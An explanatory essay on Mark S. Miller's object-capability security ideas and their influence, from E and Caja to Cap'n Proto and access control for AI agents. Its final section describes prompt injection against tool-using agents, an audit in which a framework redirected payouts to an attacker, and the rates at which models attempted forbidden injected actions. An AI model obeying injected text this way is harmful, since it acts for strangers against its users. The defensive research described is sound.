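# The influence of Mark S. Miller's object-capability ideas on software and AI thinking

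## Miller's central ideas and where they came from

Mark S. Miller is an American computer scientist who studies how programs can cooperate when the people behind them have no reason to trust one another. Miller took part in Project Xanadu, an early hypertext system, and coordinated work on the open-source programming language E. Miller also worked at Google on running other people's JavaScript safely, and is chief scientist at the smart-contract company Agoric. Two proposals recur in Miller's work. The first is that a program should be able to affect only the things it holds a reference to. The second is agoric computing, developed with K. Eric Drexler, in which programs would buy and sell computing resources in markets.

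### Access lists and the confused deputy

Most computers control programs' access to files with access control lists, which record the users who may read or write each file. When a program asks to open a file, the operating system checks whether the user who started the program is on that file's list. The program supplies only the file's name, not a credential. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) called this ambient authority, meaning power that a program exercises without selecting it. They compared it to a building where the doors have no keys and open for the right people.

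Most programs get far more power than they need. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, which sets out his ideas most fully, Miller (2006) used the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs some processor time and memory, a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for the score. On the desktop systems of the time, it could do anything the player could, including delete all the player's files and read all their email. Even a Solitaire program without malicious code is dangerous, because an attacker who exploits a bug in it gains the same power.

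Ambient authority also causes a subtler kind of accident. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy told a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and its users could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the language in a SYSX file called STAT, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

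Hardy explained why the obvious fixes failed. The compiler could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users might have good reason to write there. Blocking only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler switch between the user's authority and its own, but soon found that some applications needed more than two sources of authority. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy thought the underlying fault was that the compiler acted on authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one to use for each operation. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

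Hardy's remedy was to stop passing file names. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use, and with capabilities the same job goes like this:

1. On installing the compiler, Tymshare gives it a capability to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX.
2. The user chooses a file for the debugging output and passes the compiler a capability to that file. A user without access to BILL has no such capability to pass.
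3. The compiler writes the statistics through the capability from Tymshare and the debugging output through the capability from the user.

The compiler never has to turn a name into a file, so typing "BILL" achieves nothing. A careless programmer could still mix up the two references. Miller and colleagues concede that removing ambient authority lets programmers write a deputy that nobody can confuse, but does not guarantee that they will.

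### How an object gets a reference

Miller's object-capability model applies the same remedy inside programs, down to individual objects. In languages such as Java, a program consists of objects, which bundle code and data. Objects hold references to other objects and use them to send messages. If objects can affect each other only through these messages, an ordinary reference is a capability, and a diagram of which objects refer to which also shows which objects have access to which. Common languages come close to meeting this condition, but C++ lets a program turn a number into a reference, and Java has global variables through which two objects can interact without a reference between them.

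Miller counts four ways an object can get a reference once the gaps are closed. Suppose a word processor, a spelling checker and a document are each an object.

- Initial conditions: the checker already refers to the document when the system starts.
- Parenthood: the checker creates the document, and at that moment holds the only reference to it.
- Endowment: the word processor, which already refers to the document, creates the checker with that reference built in.
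- Introduction: the word processor refers to both of the others, and sends the checker a message containing its reference to the document.

In an object-capability system, if no chain of references joins two groups of objects, nothing inside either group can ever join them. Miller's phrase for this rule is "only connectivity begets connectivity". A programmer can therefore work out how far a hostile object could possibly reach by tracing references on a diagram, without reading the object's code.

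A plain reference gives full and permanent use of the object behind it, which is often more access than the recipient needs. The spelling checker has to read the document but should not change it. So the word processor creates a small go-between object that holds the reference to the document, answers requests to read and rejects requests to write, and gives the checker a reference to that object instead. This technique, called attenuation, needs no administrator and no new rule in the operating system.

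Revocation means switching off a capability after giving it out. Miller's method, which he took from a 1974 thesis by David Redell, is to hand out a go-between that can be switched off. The word processor calls a short function that creates two objects, a forwarder and a gate, which share a variable that starts as "true". The forwarder passes every message on to the document while the variable is true, and returns an error once it is false. Only the gate can change the variable. The word processor gives the forwarder to the checker, keeps the gate, and uses it to set the variable to false when the checking is done. The checker still has its reference, but that reference and any copies the checker has passed on no longer lead to the document.

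### Permission and authority

Miller distinguishes permission, which is what a program may do directly to the objects it can reach, from authority, which is every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. Revocation took away the checker's authority over the document but left its permissions unchanged, since the checker can still send messages to the forwarder.

A program's authority can also exceed its permissions. In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to the file where a Unix system keeps its user accounts, and a program called Bob does not. Alice writes whatever text Bob sends to the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, though a list of permissions would not show it.

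In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that each program should run with the smallest set of privileges its task requires. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), found it unclear whether "privilege" there meant permission or authority, and thought the difference enormous. A program whose only permission is to send requests to an administrator's tool that carries out any request has almost no permission but almost unlimited authority. Because the damage a program can do depends on its effects, they spoke instead of the principle of least authority, or POLA, which says that each program should have only the authority its task needs.

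Authority is harder to calculate than permission because it depends on what programs actually do. Miller's way round this is to calculate something larger that is certain to contain it. Let EA be the set of all the access, direct or indirect, that programs will eventually have. Let TA be the set that results from looking only at the diagram of references and assuming that every program does the worst it can. Let BA be the set that results from also taking into account the known behaviour of a few programs, such as the forwarder. Then

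EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

If a dangerous access is missing from BA, it is missing from EA too, so the arrangement is safe. TA is easy to compute but includes too much. It includes the possibility that the forwarder gives the checker the document itself, which the forwarder's code never does. Miller argues that earlier analysts were wrong to think they had proven capability systems unable to enforce various policies, because they looked only at permissions and ignored code like the forwarder's.

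### How much authority is adequate

How small the least authority can be depends on how users tell programs what to work on. Miller shows this with two Unix commands that both copy the file foo.txt to bar.txt:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The first command gives the program cp two file names as strings, and cp has to open the files itself. Because the user could have typed any names, cp needs permission to open every file the user can open. In the second command, the shell (the program that interprets what the user types) opens both files and gives cat two open connections, one for reading foo.txt and one for writing bar.txt. On an ordinary Unix system both programs run with all of the user's authority, even though cat needs no access to the user's files beyond those two connections.

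The comparison applies to sandboxes, which limit a program to a set of powers, often listed in a policy file before the program starts. Nobody knows at that point which file the user will want to copy, so the policy tends to allow too much or too little. In the cat style, the user grants access to a file by choosing it, so the program receives the authority when the task requires it.

### Three objections, and a test of one answer

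*Capability Myths Demolished* disputes three common beliefs about capabilities, including the belief that they are merely access lists in another notation. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, an access list is a column and a list of capabilities is a row, so the two seem to hold the same information. But Miller and colleagues point out that the table is a snapshot, which leaves out who may change the entries and how a program names the file it wants. A system of access lists must keep a file's name separate from the power to use the file, and that separation caused the problem with Hardy's compiler.

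Miller and colleagues also argue that capability systems can confine a program, contrary to the belief that they cannot because whoever holds a capability can pass it to anyone. In the object-capability model, a program can pass a capability only to something it already refers to, so a program with no outside references cannot pass capabilities out. W. E. Boebert made the best-known opposing argument in 1984. In his example, a low-clearance program stores its capability to write to a low-security area of memory in that same area. A high-clearance program, which is allowed to read the area, picks up the capability and uses it to write secrets there. Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works where capabilities are ordinary data. Most capability systems, however, keep capabilities separate from data and can set up a channel between clearance levels that carries only data.

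That reply is sound within limits that Miller acknowledges. Miller and Shapiro leave aside covert channels, such as signalling through the timing of operations. Miller also says that no machine on an open network can verify that another has no hidden connections, so confinement requires a platform that both parties are willing to rely on.

The remaining belief, that nobody can take a capability back, is wrong because a forwarder makes this possible. Jerry Leichter objected on a cryptography mailing list that this is a kind of cheating, because the paper gives capabilities an extra mechanism without considering that access lists might use one too. Bill Frantz (2015), who has written with Miller, replied in a thread titled *Capability Myths Demolished* that the paper adds no extensions to the object-capability model. Frantz is right on this point, because a forwarder is an ordinary object that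 any program can make.

Revoking access through a forwarder nevertheless requires more planning than deleting a name from an access list. The word processor must set up the forwarder before it shares the document, because it cannot take back a direct reference later. The document must also leave references to itself out of its replies, or the checker could bypass the forwarder. Miller's "membrane" prevents this by wrapping every reference that passes in either direction in its own forwarder. If the objects are on different machines, a broken connection can stop the "off" message from arriving. Miller's solution is a forwarder that shuts itself off when it loses contact, although access stays open until the timeout expires. The claim that capabilities are irrevocable is therefore false, but access lists still have an advantage when an owner decides to revoke access without having planned for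 it before sharing.

The Usenix Security conference rejected the paper in 2003, as Miller reported to a programmers' mailing list. Peter Gutmann (2015), of the University of Auckland, complained that one can "demolish" all sorts of myths with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions. His complaint is weak for revocation, which an experimental system called CAP-III had implemented by 1982. It is stronger for everyday computing, since Miller himself wrote in his thesis that every widely deployed operating system still worked the other way.

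### What Miller inherited and what Miller added

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described the basic design in 1966, when Miller was a child. In their scheme, every computation runs with a list of capabilities, each of which points to an object and specifies what the computation may do with it. The scheme also included a form of revocation. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Henry Levy's history of capability systems, lists one operation for granting a capability to a subordinate process and another for deleting it. Hardy explained why naming and permission belong together, and helped build KeyKOS, an operating system founded on capabilities that could confine programs. Miller's distinction between permission and authority adapts one that Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder drew in 1979 for the movement of information. Miller calls the four ways of getting a reference "essentially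 a restatement" of laws that Carl Hewitt and Henry Baker published in the 1970s.

Miller and co-authors gave this tradition a common vocabulary and a single model. Miller and Shapiro named the 1966 design "object-capabilities" to distinguish it from other things called capabilities. Miller's thesis described programming languages and operating systems in the same terms, worked out the bounds on authority, and collected patterns, such as the forwarder, that practitioners had used without a systematic account. It also applied the ideas in E and in CapDesk, an experimental desktop that ran applications under POLA. The contribution Miller called the most novel was a set of rules for what happens to references when a network connection fails.

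Because capabilities predate Miller's work, a later system can use them without having been influenced by him. The evidence of influence is strongest where Miller took part in the work, as with E and with Caja, Google's system for running untrusted JavaScript. It is weaker, but still direct, where a system's builders cite him. Where a system only resembles Miller's designs, the resemblance may come from Dennis and Van Horn, from KeyKOS, or from engineers who solved the same problem independently. For example, Unix file descriptors, the open connections that cat receives from the shell, are very close to capabilities, and Unix had them long before Miller wrote about them.

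## From the E language to JavaScript and network protocols

E appeared in 1997 at Electric Communities, which was building Habitats, a virtual world spread across many computers. The company released E as open source in 1998, and Miller and volunteers kept developing it. E follows the object-capability model within one computer, but its larger contribution was to extend the model to communication between computers, where messages are slow, connections fail and the machine at the other end may belong to an attacker.

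### Event loops and promises in E

Objects can disrupt one another even on a single machine with no attacker. In *Concurrency Among Strangers*, Miller, Tribble and Shapiro (2005) describe a bank account that reports each change in its balance to a finance program and a spreadsheet. Suppose the balance falls to $100 and the account notifies the finance program first. The finance program deposits $500, which sets off a new round of reports, and the spreadsheet receives the figure $600. The account then resumes the first round and sends the spreadsheet the figure $100, leaving it with the wrong balance.

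E avoids this by letting an object postpone a message. It groups objects into "vats", each with one thread of execution and a queue of waiting messages. An object can call another object in its vat and wait for the answer, or it can use an "eventual send", which puts a message in the queue and lets the object carry on. The vat finishes processing each message, including any calls it triggers, before taking the next. If the account uses eventual sends, both reports of $100 are already in the queue when the finance program makes its deposit, so the reports of $600 arrive after them.

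Objects in different vats can communicate only through eventual sends. Code in one vat therefore cannot interrupt code in another or block while waiting for it. This rules out deadlock, in which two programs each wait for the other to release something. However, an object that loops forever still freezes its own vat, and Miller and colleagues considered event loops unsuitable for work such as simulating fluids.

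E uses cryptography for references to objects on other machines, since these references cannot be memory addresses. To contact such an object, a program needs a fingerprint of the remote vat's public key, hints about where to find the vat, and a long random number that stands for the object. Nobody can feasibly guess the number, so a program can learn it only from someone who already has it. A hostile machine can break E's rules internally and pool all the references its objects hold, but it cannot create references that none of them received.

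An eventual send immediately returns a promise, which is a placeholder for the result. In E a program can send messages to a promise before the result exists, a technique called promise pipelining. For example, this line finds the size of a file in a folder on a remote machine:

`def size := root <- open("bar") <- open("foo") <- size()`

Suppose a message and its reply take 100 milliseconds, and the remote machine's own work takes almost no time.

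- Without pipelining, the program opens the folder and waits 100 ms, opens the file and waits another 100 ms, and then asks for the size. The answer arrives after 300 ms.
- With pipelining, the three requests leave together. The second is addressed to the result of the first, and the third to the result of the second. They arrive after 50 ms, the remote machine runs them in order, and the answer is back after 100 ms.

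For a chain of *n* calls with a round trip of *R*, the delay falls from *nR* to *R*. The full saving requires all the objects to be on one machine, and it is lost if the program has to look at one result before deciding what to request next.

Miller and colleagues credit the technique to Barbara Liskov and Liuba Shrira, who described it in their 1988 paper *Promises* as part of a system for remote calls. Miller's group independently reinvented it at about the same time for the hypertext system Udanax Gold, and later built a version for E in which either side could make the calls.

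E never became a mainstream language. By 2005 seven companies and two universities had used it, but its designers did not consider it ready for production, because the existing version was a slow interpreter written in Java. Its ideas spread further through JavaScript and other people's network protocols.

### Caja and untrusted web scripts

In the 2000s, all the JavaScript on a web page shared one set of global objects, and scripts could alter each other's objects. A site that included a stranger's script let that script do anything the site could do for the user. Most sites therefore removed scripts from outside content or ran them in a separate frame, where they could do little with the rest of the page.

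Google's Caja project, with Miller among its designers, tried to make such scripts safe to include. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *Caja*, set out the method:

1. A translator reads the script and rejects what it cannot make safe, such as variable names that Caja reserves for its own bookkeeping.
2. The translator rewrites the rest and adds checks that run along with the script, because JavaScript is too changeable for anyone to verify everything in advance.
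3. Each separately loaded module gets its own global environment, and Caja freezes the default objects that modules share, so that no module can tamper with them.
4. The page gives the script references to the things it may use, often through wrappers that limit what it can do with them.

A script that receives only a counter's "increase" function, for example, can raise the count and see the result, but cannot lower it.

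Google used Caja for a while to run users' scripts in Apps Script, its tool for automating documents and spreadsheets, according to a developer's retrospective, *Google Caja*. Other developers found the restrictions hard to work with. One complained on the bug tracker Launchpad that Yahoo's version disabled very common functions, including the usual one for finding an element on a page. *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja* (2008) accepted the practical need for Caja but objected that it broke progressive enhancement, the practice of building pages that work without scripts, then adding scripts as an extra.

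Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021, explaining in its notice that the project had not kept up with web security research and that Google engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. Jupyter Notebook, a popular tool for running code in a browser, still used an outdated copy of Caja to clean its input in 2021. According to Launchpad's *CVE 2021-32798*, an attacker could use a publicly known Caja bypass to run code on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious notebook.

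Google recommended its Closure toolkit to people who used Caja to clean up HTML and CSS, but named no successor for running untrusted scripts. Caja's history is evidence against its method more than against object capabilities, because a translator between every script and the browser needs constant repair as browsers change. Miller had already been looking for a way to do without a translator. In *Securing EcmaScript 5*, he described the old version of JavaScript as one of the hardest object-oriented languages to secure and the 2009 version as one of the easiest.

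### Hardened JavaScript and the event-stream attack

The 2009 version of JavaScript let programs freeze objects, so a small library could do much of what had required Caja's translator. Miller helped develop that library, first called Secure ECMAScript (SES) and now also Hardened JavaScript. Endo, a platform for running code from strangers, builds on the library, and its developers describe Miller's work as Endo's "philosophical and technical core".

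Hardened JavaScript first freezes the built-in objects. In ordinary JavaScript, a package can replace the standard function for adding an item to a list, and every other package in the program will then call the replacement. After the freeze, any attempt to do this fails.

It then runs code in compartments. A new compartment has the harmless parts of the language, such as arithmetic and lists, but no access to files or the network. The program that creates the compartment can pass in specific objects, such as a function that contacts one web address. Passing in objects this way applies Miller's rule of endowment to a whole package.

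A large application may use hundreds of packages, and deciding by hand what access to give each one would take too long. LavaMoat, a tool that works with Hardened JavaScript, inspects the packages and drafts a policy listing the global objects, system modules and other packages each one may use. Developers can review the policy before running the program.

A 2018 attack shows what this could prevent. A stranger had taken over maintenance of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package for handling streams of data, and made it depend on another package, flatmap-stream. A later version of flatmap-stream contained encrypted code aimed at Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. When Copay's developers built a release, the code inserted itself into one of the wallet's other files. Once on users' devices, it copied the private keys of wallets with large balances and sent them to the attacker.

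The attack worked because Node, the system that ran the build, gives every package all the access of the program that loads it. A package for processing streams does not need to rewrite files or contact a server. Kate Sills discussed the attack in *POLA Would Have Prevented the Event-Stream Incident*, which Agoric includes in a list of papers. The title's claim is plausible if the policy limiting each package's access covers the build as well as the finished wallet. The malicious code was encrypted, so a tool like LavaMoat would probably not have detected what access it needed and would not have granted it. But if an update openly uses the network, LavaMoat drafts a policy that allows this, and a developer who approves the new policy without reading it lets the attack through.

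MetaMask, a widely used cryptocurrency wallet, runs third-party extensions in Hardened JavaScript. Endo, the wider platform, is less mature. Its developers warned in an introduction to the software that "Endo is not Done" and called their description of it aspirational.

### What reached the JavaScript standard

The TC39 committee maintains the JavaScript standard. Each proposal passes through numbered stages and has "champions" who argue for it. Miller worked on the committee for years, with mixed results.

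The clearest success is `Object.freeze`, which makes an object's properties unchangeable. *Google Caja*, a recollection by a developer who worked with Miller, calls it "a direct result of Mark's advocacy". This is not a committee record, but it fits Miller's public part in the work. In a May 2009 talk at Google, Miller, Horwat and Samuel (2009) presented the draft of the JavaScript standard that included `Object.freeze`. Miller also co-championed a small change, added to the standard in 2019, that made all text in JSON, a common data format, valid JavaScript. That change has little to do with capabilities.

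JavaScript's promises resemble E's, but several people developed them, including Kris Kowal, who wrote the first widely used promise library and now works on Endo. In *Promises in E*, a 2013 exchange on the standards mailing list, Miller explained that promises in both languages never block. JavaScript's "then", like E's "when", registers code to run once the result arrives. JavaScript adopted this part of E's design but not pipelining.

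The proposals closest to Miller's security model have made less progress:

- Frozen Realms would have provided an environment whose built-in objects nobody could alter. An old copy of the committee's list, *ECMAScript proposals*, names Miller, Chip Morningstar and Caridy Patiño beside it. It has not become part of the language, and Hardened JavaScript provides the same protection as a library.
- Eventual send would add messages to remote objects, as in E. It reached Stage 1, where the committee agrees only to examine an idea, along with a proposal for read-only collections, as Agoric's *TC39 Proposals* reported. Endo provides its own version of eventual send.
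- ShadowRealm would let a program run code with a separate set of global objects. Ecosyste.ms lists it at Stage 2.7, with Miller as one of six champions. According to Igalia's *Summary of the February 2025 TC39 plenary* (2025), its supporters believed they had answered the committee's questions but still had to find out whether browser makers wanted to build the web parts. A copy of the committee's list, *ECMAScript proposals*, gives February 2025 as the date of the latest discussion.

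The standard therefore has some of the parts needed for object-capability programming, but a developer who wants the full protection must add a library.

### CapTP and its descendants

CapTP is the protocol that E programs use to send messages and references between machines. People have since written many versions, and not all are compatible. A message titled *Goblin semantics, and thinking through / planning for CapTP* compares CapTP to Lisp, a family of programming languages that share ideas but have no single specification.

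The most widely known descendant is Cap'n Proto, a system for remote calls by Kenton Varda. In December 2013 it gained pipelining, which *Cap'n Proto v0.4* (kentonv, 2013) announced as "Time-Traveling RPC". Cap'n Proto's *RPC Protocol* acknowledges the debt to E, describing the protocol as "based heavily on CapTP", and refers readers to *Capability Myths Demolished* for an explanation of capabilities.

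To show the effect of pipelining, Cap'n Proto (2013) published a test in which a client asked a server to work out

((5 × 2) + ((7 − 3) × 10)) / (6 − 4)

with a separate call for each of the six operations. Clients built with two other systems, Apache Thrift and ZeroC Ice, needed four round trips even when they ran independent steps at the same time. The Cap'n Proto client needed one.

Pipelining also matters for security. Cap'n Proto's developers describe a file service in which each folder and file is an object. If the connection is slow and there is no pipelining, the service's designers will be tempted to save round trips by replacing these objects with one large object that takes paths such as "bar/foo". But then nobody can hand over access to a single file, and a file's name is again separate from the power to use it, as with Hardy's compiler.

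Varda went on to lead development of Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript on Cloudflare's computers. In 2024 Workers gained built-in remote calls that can pass references to objects and functions. The following year Varda released Cap'n Web, a protocol for browsers and servers whose remote calls behave the same way. Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025) shows how it pipelines two calls, one that fetches the user's name and one that greets the user by that name:

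1. The client calls `getMyName` on object 0, the server's starting object. Results get numbers in order, so the client already knows that this result will be object 1.
2. Without waiting, the client calls `hello` on object 0 and gives object 1 as the name.
3. The client asks for object 2, the result of the second call, and the server replies "Hello, Alice!"

The numbers refer to entries in a table that the server keeps for that connection, so a client cannot obtain an object by inventing a number. A server can therefore check a user's key once and return a session object, and only clients that passed the check can call its methods. In most remote-call systems, the client has to send the key with each request. Cloudflare called Cap'n Web "highly experimental" at its release, though it was already using it in one of its developer tools.

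In *capnweb* (2025), a mailing-list thread that Jasvir Nagra started, Varda wrote that Cap'n Web is "loosely based on Cap'n Proto, which is in turn based on CapTP". Miller did not build Cap'n Web or Cap'n Proto, but Varda, who wrote both, names CapTP as their source. This makes it the best-documented case of Miller's influence on software that a large company runs.

Varda did not adopt OCapN, a project to define a version of CapTP that programs in different languages can share. He wanted to match the existing calls in Workers and keep the code small enough for browsers, and he disagreed with OCapN's approach to clearing unused objects from remote machines. He also had not realised that working versions of OCapN existed. Miller replied by asking whether Cap'n Web could add the data types that OCapN needs, and Varda was open to adding more. Kowal, who works on OCapN, thought the two were "not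 close enough" to count as one protocol but might converge. OCapN's own contributors were still settling how to represent errors, and those working in JavaScript had different needs for one basic data type from those working in Scheme.

The Spritely Institute, which builds a programming system called Goblins, is one of the groups behind the common version of CapTP. It says in *What is CapTP, and what does it enable?* that the protocol is "not original to Spritely" and that versions have existed for more than two decades.

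### Other languages, operating systems and processors

E has documented links to several smaller languages. Miller's thesis lists Joe-E, a restricted form of Java, among the work that E influenced. Fengyun Liu announced the language Jo in June 2026 and describes it as following E and Joe-E (Liu 2026). Wyvern, a research language from Carnegie Mellon University, applies object capabilities to whole modules, and its designers cite Miller. Pony combines capabilities with objects that exchange asynchronous messages, and it draws on both E and a separate tradition of message-passing languages.

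Three larger projects belong to a capability tradition that is older than Miller's work. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification. Fuchsia is the Google operating system that runs on Nest Hub displays. CHERI is a processor design in which the hardware protects references to memory. All three control access with unforgeable references, an idea that Dennis and Van Horn proposed in 1966 and KeyKOS later implemented. Their resemblance to E is therefore not evidence that Miller influenced them.

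### Why mainstream systems kept ambient authority

Existing code is the largest obstacle. Most programming languages have global objects through which any code can reach files or the network, and libraries use them freely. *Google Caja* describes removing these global objects as "a tough job". Endo's developers reply that most packages written for Node can run without changes, because few of them tamper with global objects. A policy can then provide the files or network access that a package expects. This is a good answer for packages, although the protection is coarser than in E, where a programmer can limit each object separately.

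Companies also had a commercial reason to give outside developers broad access. Nagra and Samuel (2010) argued in *On the (Same) Origin of Scripties* that the social network that gives these developers the most authority will grow. They proposed giving applications stand-ins for the real objects, so that a company could offer broad access at first and reduce it later without breaking the applications. Caja, which did not last, was meant to make this possible.

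Passing references is also tedious. If a function deep inside a program needs to write to a log, every function on the way to it must accept the log and pass it on. Liu addresses this in Jo with "contextual capabilities", which a function can receive from its surroundings without each caller passing them by hand. Java has added a similar feature called scoped values. This convenience may have a drawback, since a reader can no longer see every grant of access in the calls. Jo is too new for anyone to know how well the compromise works in large programs.

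The last objection is that people will not manage capabilities correctly. Users tend to approve permission requests without reading them, and Liu advertises Jo as "compile-time sandboxing" because the term "capability system" means little to most programmers. Miller replies that a user's ordinary choices can grant access. CapDesk worked this way, and some Linux desktops now do something similar for sandboxed applications. When the user picks a file in the system's file window, the application gets access to that file. This works well for files because the user has to choose one anyway. It helps less with access that no user chooses, such as a background program's connection to a server, where somebody still has to write a policy.

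## Controlling what AI agents can reach

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a file reader, an email account or a database. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which "servers" offer tools to the program that runs the model. Miller worried that Solitaire could do far more than a card game needs to. His worry applies even more to these agents, because the text an agent reads can change what it does.

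### How tools add up

Suppose a user connects an agent to four MCP servers, for files, a database, email and shell commands. The model can call any tool on any server at any time, so

agent's authority = files ∪ database ∪ email ∪ shell.

Finding an old email requires only one of these, but the agent also holds the other three as ambient authority. A stranger can exploit this by emailing the user an instruction to run some command. This attack, called prompt injection, places text in material an agent reads in order to redirect it. Models cannot reliably tell text they should obey from text they should only read, so the agent may run the command. It would then be using its shell access for a stranger who has none, which makes it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the code-scanning company Semgrep, draws this comparison and credits Miller and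 Dean Tribble with the term "ambient authority".

MCP's login system, OAuth, can establish that a user may use the email server, but not whether a shell command prompted by an email should run. Semgrep also warns about "sampling", which lets a server send prompts to the user's model. A remote server can use it to make the model call tools on the user's own machine. The MCP standard recommends that a person review such requests, but a program can approve them automatically and still comply.

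Common software for building agents leaves this gap open. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them let developers choose which tools the model sees, which Mellafe Zuvic calls "capability gating" although it involves no unforgeable references. None of them checks by default whether the values in a particular call are allowed. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

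Mellafe Zuvic also measured how often 27 models attempted a forbidden action when injected text presented it as part of the task. Twelve cheaper models attempted it 60.3% of the time on average, and fifteen flagship models 18.9%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The results show that a developer who relies on the model's judgement gets very different protection from different models. The tests ran in a sandbox and used one researcher's attacks, so they do not measure how often real systems are breached.

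Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with limits that an operator wrote beforehand, such as a list of permitted accounts. It blocked all 48 forbidden calls in a prepared test set. ScopeGate works more like an access list than a capability. An object-capability design would instead give the agent a tool that can pay only one merchant and has no account field.

### Semgrep's proposal and A2A

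Semgrep proposed in January 2026 that agents should obtain access for each task. It aimed the proposal at Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard through which agents ask other agents to do work. Its example is an agent that has to summarise a company's quarterly reports:

1. Request: the agent asks the file server for permission to read and list files in the first-quarter folder until 13:00, and states its purpose so that a person can review the request.
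2. Issue: the server returns a token that covers only what its advertised options, the agent's request and its own policy all allow.
3. Use: the agent cites the token in every call. The server rejects the call if the token has expired or does not cover the file and the operation.
4. Attenuate: to give part of the work to a second agent, the first obtains a weaker token, which allows reading one file until 12:30.

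If a report contains the words "delete all files", the agent may try to obey, but the server rejects the request because the agent has no token for deleting files.

The weak point is the request, because the agent writes it. An agent that has already read hostile text could ask for permission to delete, and then only the server's policy or a human reviewer would stop it. In Miller's example of `cat`, the user grants access by choosing the files, and the program has nothing to ask for. Semgrep's calls also name files by path, as the users of Hardy's compiler did. The version submitted to A2A, kurt-r2c (2025), in *SEP*, improves on this by replacing paths with handles that the server issues for particular documents. (Its date, January 2025, is probably a slip for 2026.)

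A2A did not adopt the scheme in its next two releases. By February 2026 the draft had received one reply, from a developer at Tenuo, which was building similar tokens. Version 1.0 followed in March. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that this version lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorization, and that the request can travel up a chain of agents until it reaches a person. Pausing the task does not itself grant permission. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, points out in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Semgrep's draft addressed all three. Developers could still add such a scheme as an extension.

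### Endo as a system for agents

In *Delegation technologies*, Karp (2026) asked two mailing lists in February for technologies that people could use to delegate authority to AI agents. Karp was helping an identity-standards group write requirements and already had six candidates. Miller replied the next day, suggesting Endo, his own group's software, which uses OCapN to connect machines.

Karp's requirements drew on Marc Stiegler's list of six things people do when they share access: grant it on the spot, weaken it, pass it along a chain, share it across organisations, combine it with other access and keep track of who is responsible. Karp added revoking access, and Miller said that Endo supports all seven. The exchange shows that Miller sees object capabilities as an answer for AI agents, but it is not evidence that the group chose Endo.

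Endo's user interface is called the Familiar. A prototype from April 2026 shows an agent's access changing in steps:

1. The agent starts with a reference to one document, and can reach no other file.
2. The user hands it one directory. The agent can now work there, but not in the rest of the disk.
3. The agent gets an attenuated, read-only view.

A malicious instruction in the document cannot give the agent more access, because text is not a reference. The read-only view protects files only if the agent has no other reference that lets it write to them.

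Taking access back is harder to present to users. Miller told Karp that Kowal favours cutting off everyone who received access through a given grant, which is simpler to understand, while Miller wants to let users choose whom to cut off. Kowal expected Endo to offer both. Deleting one name for an object may not be enough, since the user may have saved it under other names. The Familiar would list all the names and let the user delete some or all of them.

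Few engineers know this style of programming. In *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI*, the developer serefayar suggests running each agent in its own vat but lists a steep learning curve and limited adoption among the drawbacks.

### TACIT: checking an agent's code before it runs

Limiting which tools an agent can use does not stop it from misusing the permitted ones in combination. An agent allowed to read a confidential contract and to send messages can send the contract to someone. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called TACIT. The group works at EPFL, a Swiss university, and includes Martin Odersky, who designed the programming language Scala.

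With TACIT, the agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools one at a time. The Scala compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that break the rules. Compilers routinely check types, for example to stop a program from multiplying a name by a date. An experimental Scala feature called capture checking also records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function that takes text and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. A function of type `String -> String` cannot use any capabilities, so it can turn one piece of text into another but cannot save the text or send it anywhere.

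TACIT applies this to secrets. When a program reads a file from a folder marked as classified, the text arrives inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can work on the text only through this operation:

`def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]`

The plain arrow means `op` must be a function without capabilities, and its result is wrapped too. The agent can count the words in a secret report this way, but the compiler rejects a function that also copies the report to an ordinary file. If the agent prints the report, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real text in a separate window. For a task such as summarising, the agent can pass the wrapped text to a second, trusted model, whose answer is also wrapped.

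Odersky and colleagues credit object capabilities to both Miller's thesis and Dennis and Van Horn, and they also cite *Capability Myths Demolished*. E enforces its rules while a program runs, whereas TACIT can establish beforehand that a piece of code uses no capabilities. Because its types record every use of a capability, TACIT can also allow global objects that carry authority, which Miller's model forbids. Programmers therefore need to pass references from function to function less often.

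To test security, the group built a software project with a secret folder of passwords, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to have a right to them. They ran all 131 trials twice on each of two models, once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text.

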